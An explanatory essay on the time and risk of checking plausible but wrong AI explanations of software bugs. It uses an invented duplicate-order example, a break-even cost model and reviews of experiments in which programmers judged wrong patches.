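# The cost of checking plausible but wrong AI explanations of software bugs

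## How a wrong explanation of a bug can look right, and what checking it involves

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and correcting it. People did this themselves for most of the history of computing, but AI systems that use large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write text and code) now do a good part of it. Given a bug report, an error message or some code, they write out a cause and often a correction. Many of these explanations are right. Others name the wrong fault or the wrong mechanism but still fit much of the evidence, cite real lines of code and sound certain. Someone has to spend time checking such a near-miss explanation to find out that it is wrong, and how much time depends on what the checking involves.

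### Failure, fault and hypothesis

Programmers use the word "bug" loosely, so this section distinguishes failures from faults. A failure is the wrong behaviour that somebody observes, such as a crash or a wrong total. The fault, or root cause, is the defect in code, configuration or environment that produces the failure. The two can be far apart. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, describes how a fault leads to a failure. A programmer writes a defect, some input makes the program execute it, the execution leaves part of the program's internal state wrong, and the wrong state spreads until it becomes visible from outside. This process can stop at any step. A defect that no input reaches has no effect, and later code may overwrite a wrong value before anyone notices, which is one reason some bugs are intermittent.

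A programmer who is debugging sees the failure and works backwards to its cause, usually by forming a debugging hypothesis, which is a testable statement about which fault produces the failure and how. Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) found in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* that programmers' own first hypotheses are usually wrong. In *Scientific Debugging*, a textbook chapter, Zeller describes a method in which the programmer derives a prediction from the hypothesis, runs an experiment, and compares the result with the prediction. If the prediction holds, the programmer refines the hypothesis; if it fails, they look for another. Zeller calls a hypothesis a "diagnosis" only if it explains everything seen so far and also predicts what comes next, including that the fix will stop the failure.

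Starr and Storey (2026) point out in *Theory of Troubleshooting* that experts often start debugging with no hypothesis and look around until the behaviour begins to make sense. Someone given an AI explanation instead has a finished hypothesis before looking at anything.

In the strict sense used here, a defect causes a failure if the failure would not have occurred without it. Proving this takes two runs, one in which the failure happens and another in which only the suspected cause has changed and the failure does not happen. Zeller concludes that reading code, however carefully, can reveal an error but cannot prove that the error produced this particular failure.

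### One bug, two explanations

A few times a week, a customer of an invented online shop places one order and receives two. The app on the customer's phone sends a request to the shop's server, which writes the order to a database and sends back a reply. Before writing the order, the server checks whether the same customer has an identical order still in processing. If so, it writes nothing.

An engineer pastes the complaints and the server code into an AI system and gets a confident answer. According to the answer, the customer taps the button twice, and two requests arrive within milliseconds of each other. The server checks for an existing order for each request before it has written an order for either, so it finds none and writes two. Programmers call this a race condition. The recommended patch is a database lock, which makes one request wait until the server has finished checking and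 writing for the other.

The answer is wrong because the app disables the button after one tap, so double taps never reach the server. However, if the app gets no reply within ten seconds, it automatically sends the order again. Sometimes the server completes the order but its reply arrives late or never. By the time the repeat comes in, the original has left processing, so the check finds nothing and the server writes a second order.

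Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a post on the blog of the payments company Stripe, describes this as one of the ordinary ways a request can go wrong: the call succeeds, but the connection breaks before the server can report the success. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* also warns that a request that times out may still have taken effect. Leach's solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the app attaches to each order and reuses every time it repeats the request. When the server receives the same identifier again, it returns the stored result.

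Almost all of the engineer's evidence fits both explanations. The two orders in each pair are identical. Duplicates cluster on busy evenings, when more requests coincide and more replies come late. Customers with poor reception complain most, and they are the ones likely both to tap impatiently and to lose a reply. The server's error log is empty because both requests succeeded on the server. Nobody can reproduce the problem on a laptop with one user and a fast connection. The code does lack a lock, which is probably the most persuasive evidence.

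The time between the arrivals of the two requests distinguishes the two explanations. It would be a fraction of a second for a double tap and ten seconds for an automatic repeat. Suppose the server's log shows that the original request arrived at 19:04:11, the order was complete at 19:04:12 and the second request arrived at 19:04:21. The two requests never overlapped, so no lock could have prevented the duplicate. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from its book on running large services, recommends tests like this, with mutually exclusive outcomes that rule one group of hypotheses in and another out.

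Suppose the engineer adds the lock without looking at the log. Some of the duplicates stop. When the database is very slow, the repeat can arrive while the original request is stuck between its check and its write, and without a lock both would write an order. The lock makes the repeat wait, after which it finds the original in processing and writes nothing. Repeats that arrive after the original has left processing still create duplicate orders. But because duplicates are rarer and the tests pass, the engineer's explanation appears to be confirmed. The lock is a plausible patch, the usual term for a change that passes the available tests whether or not it removes the fault.

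Such confirmation is weak when failures are rare. If duplicates occur at random twice a week on average and the lock halves that rate, the chance of a week with no duplicates is e<sup>−1</sup>, about 37%. Even if the lock did nothing, the chance would be e<sup>−2</sup>, about 14%. The engineer would have to wait three weeks for the chance of seeing no duplicates with the half-working lock to fall below 5%.

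### The steps of checking

A thorough check of an AI explanation has five steps.

1. Reproduce the failure, preferably on demand and in a test copy of the system. The AI explanation suggests a recipe, two requests at the same instant, and the recipe works, because the missing lock is a genuine defect. That shows one way in which duplicates could arise. It does not show how the customers' duplicates arose. Placing one order and blocking the reply would reproduce those.
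2. Read the cited code. This is cheap, and how much it catches depends on the error. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, distinguish claims that refer to the wrong thing or to something that does not exist, claims that misstate what a real thing does, claims that leave out relevant cases, and claims that hold only under some conditions but come without that limit. A search exposes a nonexistent function in seconds. A false statement about a real function looks fine until somebody traces the code.
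3. Test a prediction that only this hypothesis makes. Here that means the arrival times.
4. Apply the fix under the conditions that reproduce the failure, then undo it and see whether the failure returns. In the test copy with the blocked reply, the duplicates continue with the lock in place.
5. Look for other causes. Google notes that several factors may produce a failure jointly, none of them sufficient alone, and that in live systems engineers often have to settle for a probable cause.

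A right explanation saves the checker from reading unrelated code and from forming and discarding hypotheses. It also shortens reproduction, because a correct account of the mechanism shows how to trigger the bug. Once the explanation's distinctive prediction has held, and the failure has stopped with the fix applied and returned with it removed, the checker can cut short the search for other causes. The checker still has to read the relevant code and run the distinguishing test, because until then a right explanation and a near miss look alike. If the explanation is wrong, the checker goes through each step up to the one that exposes the error, and then still has to diagnose the bug.

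### Four kinds of near miss

An explanation of a bug makes several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. For failures in cloud services, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) splits a diagnosis into the fault's location, its type, and the path along which its effects spread.

The lock explanation identifies the right place in the code but the wrong mechanism. It points to the server function that writes the duplicate, which is also where the server should recognise a repeat. Someone who knows the faulty line but not the condition that triggers the failure does not yet know what to change. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small function that should return the middle one of three numbers. Statistics over test runs identify the faulty line, but a passing test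 also executes it, and the result is wrong only when one input is smaller than another.

The reverse error is to describe the right mechanism but put it in the wrong place. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a repeat after a timeout but attribute it to the payment company's server instead of the shop's app. This happened with a real bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display. The function that saves figures stored the doubled number, so every save and reload doubled it again. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes an AI system that correctly identified the doubling but edited four files of display code to prevent it. The accepted fix was three lines in the function that saves the figure.

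Sometimes an explanation mistakes a symptom for the cause. It is true that the warehouse ships two parcels because the database holds two orders, but a patch that makes the warehouse ignore one order still leaves the customer's card charged twice. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases from software that runs across many machines, reports that a visible symptom often exposes only downstream effects, and that a patch may suppress the symptom without fixing the cause. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) contains instructions that forbid AI systems from making the typical patches of this kind: catching an error and ignoring it, forcing a bad output into an acceptable value, or writing a special case for the one example in the bug report.

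A causal chain that is true but incomplete is probably the hardest wrong explanation to reject, because someone checking it line by line finds nothing false. For example, an AI might explain duplicate orders by saying, "The server answers slowly on busy evenings, so the app times out and sends the order again." This is correct, and a faster server would remove many of the duplicates, but those caused by dropped connections would remain. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write software, has a category for the resulting patches, which fix one path through the code but leave an equivalent path broken.

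These kinds can overlap. Anyone who thinks the fault is in the app will say that the lock explanation also gets the location wrong. Zeller describes a similar case, in which a library does not work as documented and its supplier refuses to change it. Zeller says that where the error lies "depends on whom you ask".

### Where people meet AI explanations

The simplest case is chat, where the person asking usually has the failing program at hand, knows something about it, and can try a suggestion within minutes.

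Much other checking happens in code review. Software teams keep an agreed main copy of their code, and a programmer who wants to change it opens a pull request, which shows the new lines next to the old ones and describes their purpose. Another programmer reads it, may ask questions or request changes, and approves or rejects it. Automated tests usually run as well. Once approved, the change is merged into the main copy. Coding agents, AI systems that read code, run commands and edit files over many steps with little human input, now open their own pull requests to fix bugs. The reviewer may never have seen the failure. For the duplicate orders, an agent could submit the lock, a clear account of the race, and a new test with two simultaneous requests that fails without the lock and passes with it. The race would be real and the lock would prevent it, but the race would not be the cause of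 the duplicate orders that customers complained about.

Engineers diagnose incidents while a live service is failing. Google tells its engineers to get the system working as well as they can before looking for the root cause. Engineers may have no safe way to reproduce the failure, and acting on a wrong explanation can prolong the outage as well as take up their time.

Outsiders send software projects AI-written bug reports, including reports of supposed security holes. The people who maintain the project, often unpaid, must then check whether there is any failure at all. The sender may know only what the AI wrote about the code, and so be unable to answer questions about it.

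### What the verification burden consists of

Checking time is the time people spend deciding whether an explanation or patch is right. They spend it on right explanations as well as wrong ones. The verification burden includes this time and the problems that wrong explanations cause outside the check.

A wrong explanation can send an engineer on a detour. The engineer writes the lock, tests it and perhaps rearranges other code around it before anyone doubts the explanation. The detour can continue even after someone does, because of anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to influence later search. An engineer who has given up on the lock may spend an afternoon looking for some other database problem and never open the app's code.

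Checking an explanation can also involve waiting for a test run, a reviewer, the next release, or an intermittent failure to come back. The three weeks in the duplicate-orders case take up little of the engineer's labour, because the engineer can work on something else, but customers continue to receive double orders during that time.

The remaining part consists of undetected errors. A false acceptance occurs when a reviewer judges a wrong explanation or patch to be right. If the reviewer approves the lock and the team closes the complaint, other people later have to deal with refunds, support calls and a second investigation that starts from a written record of the wrong cause. Checking time includes none of this, so a review that accepts the lock after five minutes looks efficient by that measure.

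## A cost model: when checking takes more than doing the work

Someone who asks an AI for the cause of a bug expects to spend less time reading and checking the answer than finding the cause alone. Whether they do depends on how often the AI is right, how long the checks take, and how much extra work a wrong answer causes afterwards. A short formula can combine these if all the work is measured in minutes.

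### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a programmer needs S minutes to diagnose and fix the bug unaided. Writing a prompt and waiting for the AI's answer takes q minutes. A share p of the AI's explanations are right. Judging a right one takes t<sub>c</sub> minutes on average, and judging a wrong one takes t<sub>w</sub>.

After rejecting a wrong explanation, the programmer still has the bug. Diagnosing it takes S, plus a detour d for the time lost in the wrong part of the code. But the programmer will also accept some wrong explanations. Call the share of these m, and the loss from each one L, which covers the second investigation, the refunds and whatever else follows. A wrong explanation then costs, on average,

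C<sub>w</sub> = t<sub>w</sub> + (1 − m)(S + d) + mL.

A right explanation costs only t<sub>c</sub>, if the programmer always recognises it and has nothing left to do afterwards. Using the AI therefore takes q + p·t<sub>c</sub> + (1 − p)·C<sub>w</sub> minutes on average. Setting this equal to S and solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

p<sup>∗</sup> = (q + C<sub>w</sub> − S) / (C<sub>w</sub> − t<sub>c</sub>).

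If S is less than q + t<sub>c</sub>, the result is above 100%. Even an AI that was always right would waste time, because prompting it and confirming the answer would take longer than fixing the bug without it. This is probably the case for typing errors that the error message already points to.

*Program Repair* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports a small experiment with students and machine-generated patches. Its averages give example values of S = 21.8, t<sub>c</sub> = 7.3 and t<sub>w</sub> = 10.3 minutes. If q and d are zero and the programmer catches every error, each right answer saves 14.5 minutes and each wrong one wastes 10.3. The AI then breaks even when about 42% (10.3/24.8) of its answers are right, so it could save time even if it were wrong more often than right.

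The students accepted 76% of the wrong patches. If each of those adds an hour of work later, C<sub>w</sub> rises from 32 to 61 minutes and the break-even accuracy rises from 42% to 73%. If each adds ten hours, the break-even accuracy is 97%. Even if the students had caught every error, including three minutes of prompting and a ten-minute detour, both previously set to zero, would raise the break-even accuracy from 42% to 67%.

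I would be wrong to read any of these percentages as a measurement.

These figures come from one experiment with 20 participants, eight Java bugs and repair tools that did not use language models. The 21.8 minutes is the average for students who had a list of suspicious lines but no patch. A group without the list averaged just under 18 minutes, and using that average instead would raise the 42% to 49%.

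Treating the work as finished once a right answer is confirmed also overstates the AI's benefit, because someone still has to apply, test and submit the fix. Students who received a correct patch spent 19.8 minutes on the whole task, only two minutes less than those without one. If a right answer saves two minutes, the break-even accuracy is 84% even when the programmer catches every error.

The formula also makes unaided work look better than it is, because it assumes that such work always ends in a correct fix. Of the 23 patches from students who had only the list of lines, seven were wrong. If each of those also adds an hour, the 73% drops to 44%. A comparison that counts the AI's undetected errors but not the programmer's can easily give the wrong result.

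### When to check at all

A programmer could also skip the check and accept whatever the AI proposes, at a cost of q + (1 − p)L. Checking catches a share 1 − m of the wrong explanations. Each catch avoids the loss L but leaves the programmer with a diagnosis to do, at S + d. Checking is therefore worth the time if

(1 − p)(1 − m)(L − S − d) > p·t<sub>c</sub> + (1 − p)·t<sub>w</sub>.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the checker misses 20% of its errors, and the other times are as before. A check takes 7.5 minutes on average, and one check in 25 catches an error. If an undetected error costs 60 minutes, checking saves only 1.5 minutes per explanation, so it does not pay. If an undetected error costs 600 minutes, checking saves 23 minutes and clearly does. The dividing line moves with the accuracy of the AI:

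| Share of explanations that are right | Loss per undetected error above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44 minutes |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 3½ hours |
| 99% | 15½ hours |

People thus have less reason to check a more accurate AI, but whether they should skip the check depends on the stakes. Skipping it is sensible for a misaligned button in an internal tool. For a fault that charges customers twice, 15 hours of later work is a low estimate of the harm, and checking is still worthwhile at 99% accuracy. Teams may also give more important bugs to better AI systems, so the stakes could rise with accuracy.

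Careless checking can be worse than none. If a checker misses 76% of errors and the AI is right 95% of the time, an accepted error must waste nearly 11 hours before checking saves time. In the earlier example with a one-hour loss, using the AI would break even at 64% accuracy if everything were accepted unread, but at 73% if it were checked as poorly as the students did.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers a user who cannot check reliability task by task. That user adopts the AI if its average benefit is at least zero, and accepts the bad results along with the good. A reviewer who can tell which answers are doubtful can do better by checking only those. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimated how much this helps with financial documents. People had to review all of the AI's output when it gave no confidence level, but only 49% when it cited sources and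 stated its confidence. In 17 of 20 set-ups, this kept the remaining errors within a 1% limit. The reduction in checking may not carry over to debugging, since near-miss explanations tend to sound as certain as correct ones.

The rule also doesn't specify whose loss L is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to use an AI and how hard to check it, while the employer bears most of the damage from failures. In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, so handing over a task unchecked lowers the expected result by 1.4 units for the worker and 2.6 for the employer. A worker who is poor at checking will hand over any task that would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer always loses overall on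 these tasks, because it gains at most 1.5 units from the effort saved.

In this model, a worker uses the AI for every task of a given kind or for none, so a small change in the worker's ability or in the AI can move them straight from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. This means a better AI can make results worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker's cost of handing over a task is only 0.7 units, and some people who used to do the work themselves with a 75% success rate now submit the AI's less reliable work unchecked.

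Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 radiology cases. The clinician got every diagnosis right in 45% of cases alone and 40% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. On the model's assumptions, the clinician corrected errors as if detecting only 9% of them, despite spending most of the remaining time on verification. Data from one clinician cannot validate the model, but they show that time savings and worse results can occur together.

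### Several hypotheses and a shared reviewer

AI systems often list possible causes, usually with the most likely first, but testing them in that order is not always quickest. Suppose two hypotheses exclude each other, have probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and take t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> minutes to test. Starting with the first takes t<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)t<sub>2</sub> minutes on average, and starting with the second takes t<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)t<sub>1</sub>. The first order is quicker if p<sub>1</sub>/t<sub>1</sub> is greater than p<sub>2</sub>/t<sub>2</sub>. The same comparison works for any neighbouring pair in a longer list, so the quickest order on average starts with the hypothesis that has the highest probability per minute of testing.

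Suppose the AI gives three possible causes for the duplicate orders: a double tap (60% likely), an automatic repeat (30%) and an error at the payment company (10%). Simulating double taps under load takes an hour, reading the log takes five minutes, and asking the payment company takes 20. Testing in order of probability takes 64 minutes on average, while reading the log first reduces the average to 49. The real advantage would be larger, because the rule assumes that each test concerns only one hypothesis, and the arrival times in the log also bear on the double tap. The rule also assumes that tests give clear answers, but the result from the half-working lock was unclear.

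So far the model has counted only one person's working time. When a single senior engineer reviews everyone's fixes, waiting time matters too. In the simplest queue, where submissions arrive at random and review times vary a good deal, the average time from submission to the end of review is the average review time divided by 1 − u, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews take ten minutes on average, the total averages 50 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 100 minutes at 90%. An increase of one eighth in either the number of submissions or the average review time is enough to cause that doubling.

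*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula, in which waits also grow with the variability of the work. It compares manual tasks that take about an hour each with AI-assisted tasks that need half an hour of review. In 15% of the AI-assisted tasks, review misses an error that later takes more than two hours to repair. The AI-assisted tasks still average only 51 minutes each. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait before work starts of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. The wait is shorter with AI only when tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours.

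Bartolucci and Vivo also derive how much checking a rational reviewer does when time spent on one item delays the others. Suppose each minute of checking removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. A reviewer with time to spare should spend 11 minutes checking an explanation that has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the queue is so long that each minute of review uses up three minutes in total, the reviewer should not check the same explanation at all. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's own calculations, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the reviewer raises the minimum risk that triggers a check from 11% to 33%. The reviewer in this model checks less because time is scarcer, not because of laziness or too much trust, and this can happen just when more of the work is wrong.

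### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the case for AI assistance rests on the belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In the break-even formula, if checking an explanation always takes the same fraction of S, the time diagnosis takes, then the break-even accuracy equals that fraction, provided that using the AI takes no other time and no errors are missed. An AI therefore has to be right one time in ten to break even if checking takes a tenth as long as diagnosis, and nine times in ten if it takes nine tenths as long.

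Checking a solution can be harder than producing one, although puzzles and passwords make the opposite seem obvious. A related idea in computer science is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. But NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check. For other problems, checking can be the harder task. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. The author can choose to write a simple program, while the checker must handle any program it is given.

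The checker can send back anything too obscure and ask for a version that is easier to check. This works well for new code but less well for a bug, because the programmer can ask for a clearer explanation or a decisive test but cannot make the cause itself simpler.

Experiments on AI models give the belief limited support. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. But a model that approved every step would judge correctly exactly the share it had solved correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval. It also does not measure effort.

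How much checking helps depends on the kind of task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how much answers improved when a model kept generating them until a verifier accepted one, and found larger gains for logic and mathematics than for factual recall. Explanations of bugs usually involve both logic and factual recall. Tracing a value through a function resembles logic, whereas a claim about how a library behaves under load depends on knowing a fact. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models almost never produced a right answer on one family of scientific tasks, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. On resistor networks, however, models that failed to reconstruct the solution made systematic errors in checking it, even after reasoning at length.

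The same division seems plausible for debugging, although programmers are not language models. Checking an explanation takes far less work than diagnosing the bug when there is a quick, decisive test, such as looking at the arrival times in the shop's log. Without the log, the engineer would have to work out how the app, the network and the server interact, which is most of the original diagnosis.

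*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes similar work in checking scientific papers, including recovering the author's unstated assumptions. An author structures the argument once, but every reader has to reconstruct it. If two reviewers each had to rebuild an AI explanation at the times used above, the required accuracy would rise from 42% to 74%, and with three reviewers even perfect accuracy would not be enough. But teams also review human fixes, so only the extra review time should count against the AI.

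### How economists model the cost of verification

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model verification as the main limit on how much an economy gains from AI. The cost of verifying a task is the verifier's wage times the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, divided by the verifier's experience. That time is milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports and years for a venture investment. Firms verify a task only if the cost is below a budget, which depends on what failure would cost them. Tasks that an AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to verify fall into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone".

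The three-week wait for another duplicate order adds little to t<sub>w</sub> in the break-even formula. Catalini and colleagues instead count the whole wait as a cost, because they hold the verifier responsible for the outcome until it is known. For a bug, this seems right to the extent that damage builds up during the wait. In their model, more experienced engineers verify faster, but their higher pay can outweigh the time saved. If an engineer with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much, verification by that engineer costs about 40% more.

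Catalini and colleagues do not include the share of right answers in their cost of verification, so their model cannot show how accurate an AI must be before it saves time. It is more useful for explaining why firms skip checks. A firm that bears only part of the damage from its errors will spend too little on finding them, and according to MIT Sloan's summary of the work, unaudited code often ships anyway. Using another AI as the checker would lower the measured cost, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two AIs may share blind spots. The experiments in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* support this concern, with smaller gains when a model checked its own answers or those of a related model.

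*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that AI agents can reduce the cost of obtaining AI output without reducing the cost of verifying it as much. In the break-even formula, this means q can fall to zero while t<sub>c</sub> and t<sub>w</sub> stay the same. If checking is hard only because good tools for it don't exist yet, it should get easier as tools improve.

The models differ most in what happens after a checker catches an error. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker redoes the whole task, as in the break-even formula. Bartolucci and Vivo's model counts the review and the errors that escape it, but does not separately count redoing work that the reviewer rejects, which makes AI look more favorable. Neither model includes a detour. Huang and colleagues also consider a variant in which the AI's failed attempt makes the second try easier. A near miss such as the lock explanation could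 do the same by pointing to the right function.

In the formula, such help makes d negative. With the earlier times and every error caught, if a rejected explanation saves ten minutes of later search, it nearly makes up for the time spent checking it, and the break-even accuracy falls to 2%. If it adds ten minutes instead, the break-even accuracy is 58%. Only experiments with programmers can show which is more typical of near-miss explanations.

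## Experiments that gave programmers wrong fixes and wrong hypotheses

Several research groups have given programmers a wrong fix or a wrong hypothesis and recorded how they responded. Most of the wrong fixes came from repair tools older than today's AI systems. A typical tool ranks the lines of a program by how likely they are to contain the bug, tries many small edits on the top ones, and reports an edit that makes all the project's tests pass. The programmer gets a plausible patch with no explanation of the cause, sometimes in code that no person would write. A current AI system would add a fluent explanation, which could make an error harder to suspect, or easier to find because there are more claims to test. These experiments are therefore evidence about how people check, not about how good today's tools are.

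### Judging a single patch

Zhang and colleagues measured checking most directly, and the example values in the cost model come from the times in their study. They divided 20 graduate students into five groups with similar experience and gave everyone the same eight bugs from real Java libraries, for a total of 160 repair tasks. One group worked unaided, and another received a list of suspicious lines. The other three groups each received reports from one repair tool. Depending on the bug, a report contained a correct patch, a wrong patch that passed the tests, or only a log of failed attempts. Participants knew that patches could be wrong, and anyone who received a patch had to judge it and report how long that took.

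The participants correctly judged 21 of the 23 right patches (91%) but only 5 of the 21 wrong ones (24%), although they spent longer on the wrong ones (10.3 minutes against 7.3).

The 91% approval rate for right patches is less impressive given that the participants also approved 16 of the 21 wrong ones, and 37 of the 44 patches overall. If approval had nothing to do with whether a patch was right, a gap at least this large in favour of the right patches would still occur about one time in six. So the experiment can't rule out that these students were unable to tell right patches from wrong ones. They spent longer on the wrong patches, which suggests that something about those patches bothered them, but the wrong patches may also have been for harder bugs.

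After judging the patch, participants submitted their own fix. The last column of this table shows the average time divided by the share of fixes that were right.

| What the participant received | Fixes that were right | Minutes per task | Minutes per right fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of suspicious lines | 70% | 21.8 | 31 |
| Log without a patch | 73% | 21.3 | 29 |
| Right patch | 90% | 19.8 | 22 |
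| Wrong patch | 23% | 17.0 | 74 |

(Zhang and colleagues print 88% for the right patches, but their own count, 28 of 31, gives 90%.)

People with a wrong patch finished almost five minutes sooner than people with only the list of lines, presumably because most of them believed the patch and stopped looking. Anyone who measured only time would conclude that wrong patches save it. Zhang and colleagues consider the time differences too small to count, which would mean that wrong patches had no effect on time but a very large effect on correctness. Most of the verification burden in this experiment was undetected errors.

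One of the bugs was in a mathematical routine that should refuse to run when a function has the same sign at all the points it receives. Some participants who had only the list of lines fixed it, but nobody who had a report from either of two tools did. Both tools had proposed a wrong patch. Correct patches did help with other bugs, and two of the eight were solved only by people who had one. The correct fix for one of these two was to delete code that gave white space special treatment, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that people rarely think of fixing a bug by deletion alone.

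Longer lists of patches did not obviously help. One tool, PraPR, reported every patch that passed the tests, about five per bug, as compiled code that participants first had to translate back into Java. Its users recognised three of five correct patches, while users of the other two tools, which each reported a single patch in source code, recognised all 18.

With only 21 judgments of wrong patches, the true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 45%, even if the judgments were independent. They weren't, because the same few people made them. Some judgments are also missing, since people with a right patch submitted 31 fixes but judged only 23 patches. Participants estimated their own judging times, while the software recorded the task times.

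### Larger groups and working engineers

Wrong patches also did harm, though less, in larger experiments. Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) recruited 95 people for *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*: 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies, and 23 workers, mostly developers, from an online marketplace for small jobs. They worked on five real Java bugs, and for each bug they received either the name of the faulty method, a high-quality patch or a low-quality patch. They submitted 337 fixes. The share of correct fixes was 48% with the method name alone, 71% with the high-quality patch and 33% with the low-quality one.

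The drop from 48% to 33% is not quite statistically significant after adjusting for experience, type of participant and bug (p = 0.09). Both patches for each bug passed the tests, and the "high-quality" patch was the one that developers and students had rated as more acceptable in an earlier survey. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, a later paper by another group (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019), reports that the high-quality patch repaired the defect in only three of the five cases. The high-quality group therefore included some wrong patches, so the comparison probably understates the difference between the effects of correct and wrong patches.

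The hints ranked in the same order for students, engineers and online workers, with low-quality patches last, so the result is harder to dismiss as a weakness of students. The engineers did better overall and took about a third as long as the students. The type of hint explained only 1% of the variation in debugging time, whereas the type of participant explained 20% and the particular bug 16%.

One low-quality patch, which deleted the whole faulty block inside a loop, did no harm. Tao and colleagues suggest that it looked too simple to be true. If so, crudely wrong patches may be safer than nearly correct ones.

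In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) tested 40 developers with a median of six years' experience on nine bugs from real Java projects, in 160 sessions. Participants had either the project's tests alone or the tests plus a suggested patch. A wrong patch that passed every test cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 65%. A developer who would otherwise succeed 70% of the time would succeed 45% of the time. Wrong patches cut the odds of success by 87% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and low-quality patches cut them by 46% in Tao and colleagues'.

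In Eladawy and colleagues' experiment, correct patches from the tools multiplied the odds of success by about 140 and also made the work faster. The multiple is that large mostly because almost nobody with a correct patch failed, but also because the comparison group had no hint about where the bug was.

Developers were more likely to submit something when they had a suggestion of any kind. A team given wrong suggestions would therefore see more submissions but fewer correct ones. Eladawy and colleagues found no significant difference in how the suggestions affected novices and experienced developers. With 40 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the common assumption that senior staff will catch mistakes that junior staff miss.

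The developers in Eladawy and colleagues' study still had a strong positive impression of the tools. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 16 of 17 students thought that repair tools could help people fix bugs, though only eight were willing to use one. Being misled by a patch evidently does not reliably put people off the tools, probably because they don't find out that they were misled.

### Wrong hypotheses that came with a test

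Alaboudi and LaToza got a much more encouraging result by offering hypotheses instead of patches. Their 20 participants came from a graduate course, though many worked full-time as developers. Each debugged three web programs of about 40 lines, taken from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. For each bug, they received no aid, two places in the code to suspect, or two hypotheses with instructions for testing them. In each pair, the first item was wrong and the second was right.

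In one program, a figure on a web page was supposed to move when clicked but didn't. The wrong hypothesis was that the code attached no action to the click, and it came with instructions to check for one. The correct hypothesis was that the code set the new position incorrectly, with instructions to check the position's value and unit.

Without aid, most of the participants' hypotheses were wrong. After running the program but before seeing its code, they got 3 of 27 right. By the end, when they could read, edit and run everything, they got 15 of 38 right (39%). They fixed 11 of 20 bugs unaided, 13 of 20 with the suspicious places and 16 of 20 with the two hypotheses. Success was therefore 55% unaided and 80% with the hypotheses. Alaboudi and LaToza describe the hypotheses as making success six times more likely, but six is an odds ratio, adjusted for experience and task difficulty. Debugging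 times did not differ significantly.

The suspicious places made no significant difference to success. In 2011, Parnin and Orso had students debug with and without a ranked list of suspicious statements, and also found that such lists do not reliably help. One of Alaboudi and LaToza's participants explained that the marked lines narrowed the search but did not show how to fix the code. A right hypothesis wasn't always enough either, since in six of the 20 failed attempts the participant had written down the right cause before being allowed to edit the code.

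Before this experiment, Alaboudi and LaToza had studied recordings of three programmers who broadcast their work online. All three ran into wrong explanations, some their own and some from other people on the internet. One copied a fix from a Stack Overflow post that seemed to describe the same problem, got the same error again and ended the session. The actual cause was a wrong parameter, which the post didn't cover. Another spent about 20 minutes testing causes suggested on Stack Overflow, until two viewers proposed the right one. The programmer then found the fix with a three-word search. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that plausible wrong explanations could take a long time to rule out before AI wrote any.

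### Why the hypotheses helped and the wrong patches did not

Alaboudi and LaToza always showed participants the right hypothesis alongside the wrong one, whereas most of Zhang and colleagues' participants with a wrong patch had no right one to compare it with. This may explain part of the difference in results, but it can't explain all of it, because Cambronero and colleagues also supplied the right answer and it didn't help.

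The participants were 12 doctoral students, most of whom rated themselves expert in the programming language C. All worked on two bugs, one in software for reading image files and one in PHP, a language for building websites. Half were told exactly which line was faulty. The other half received five patches for each bug. All five changed the faulty line and passed all the tests, but only one was correct. The group with patches produced no more correct fixes than the other group and was no faster. Seven of its 12 submissions were supplied patches left unchanged, and most of those were wrong.

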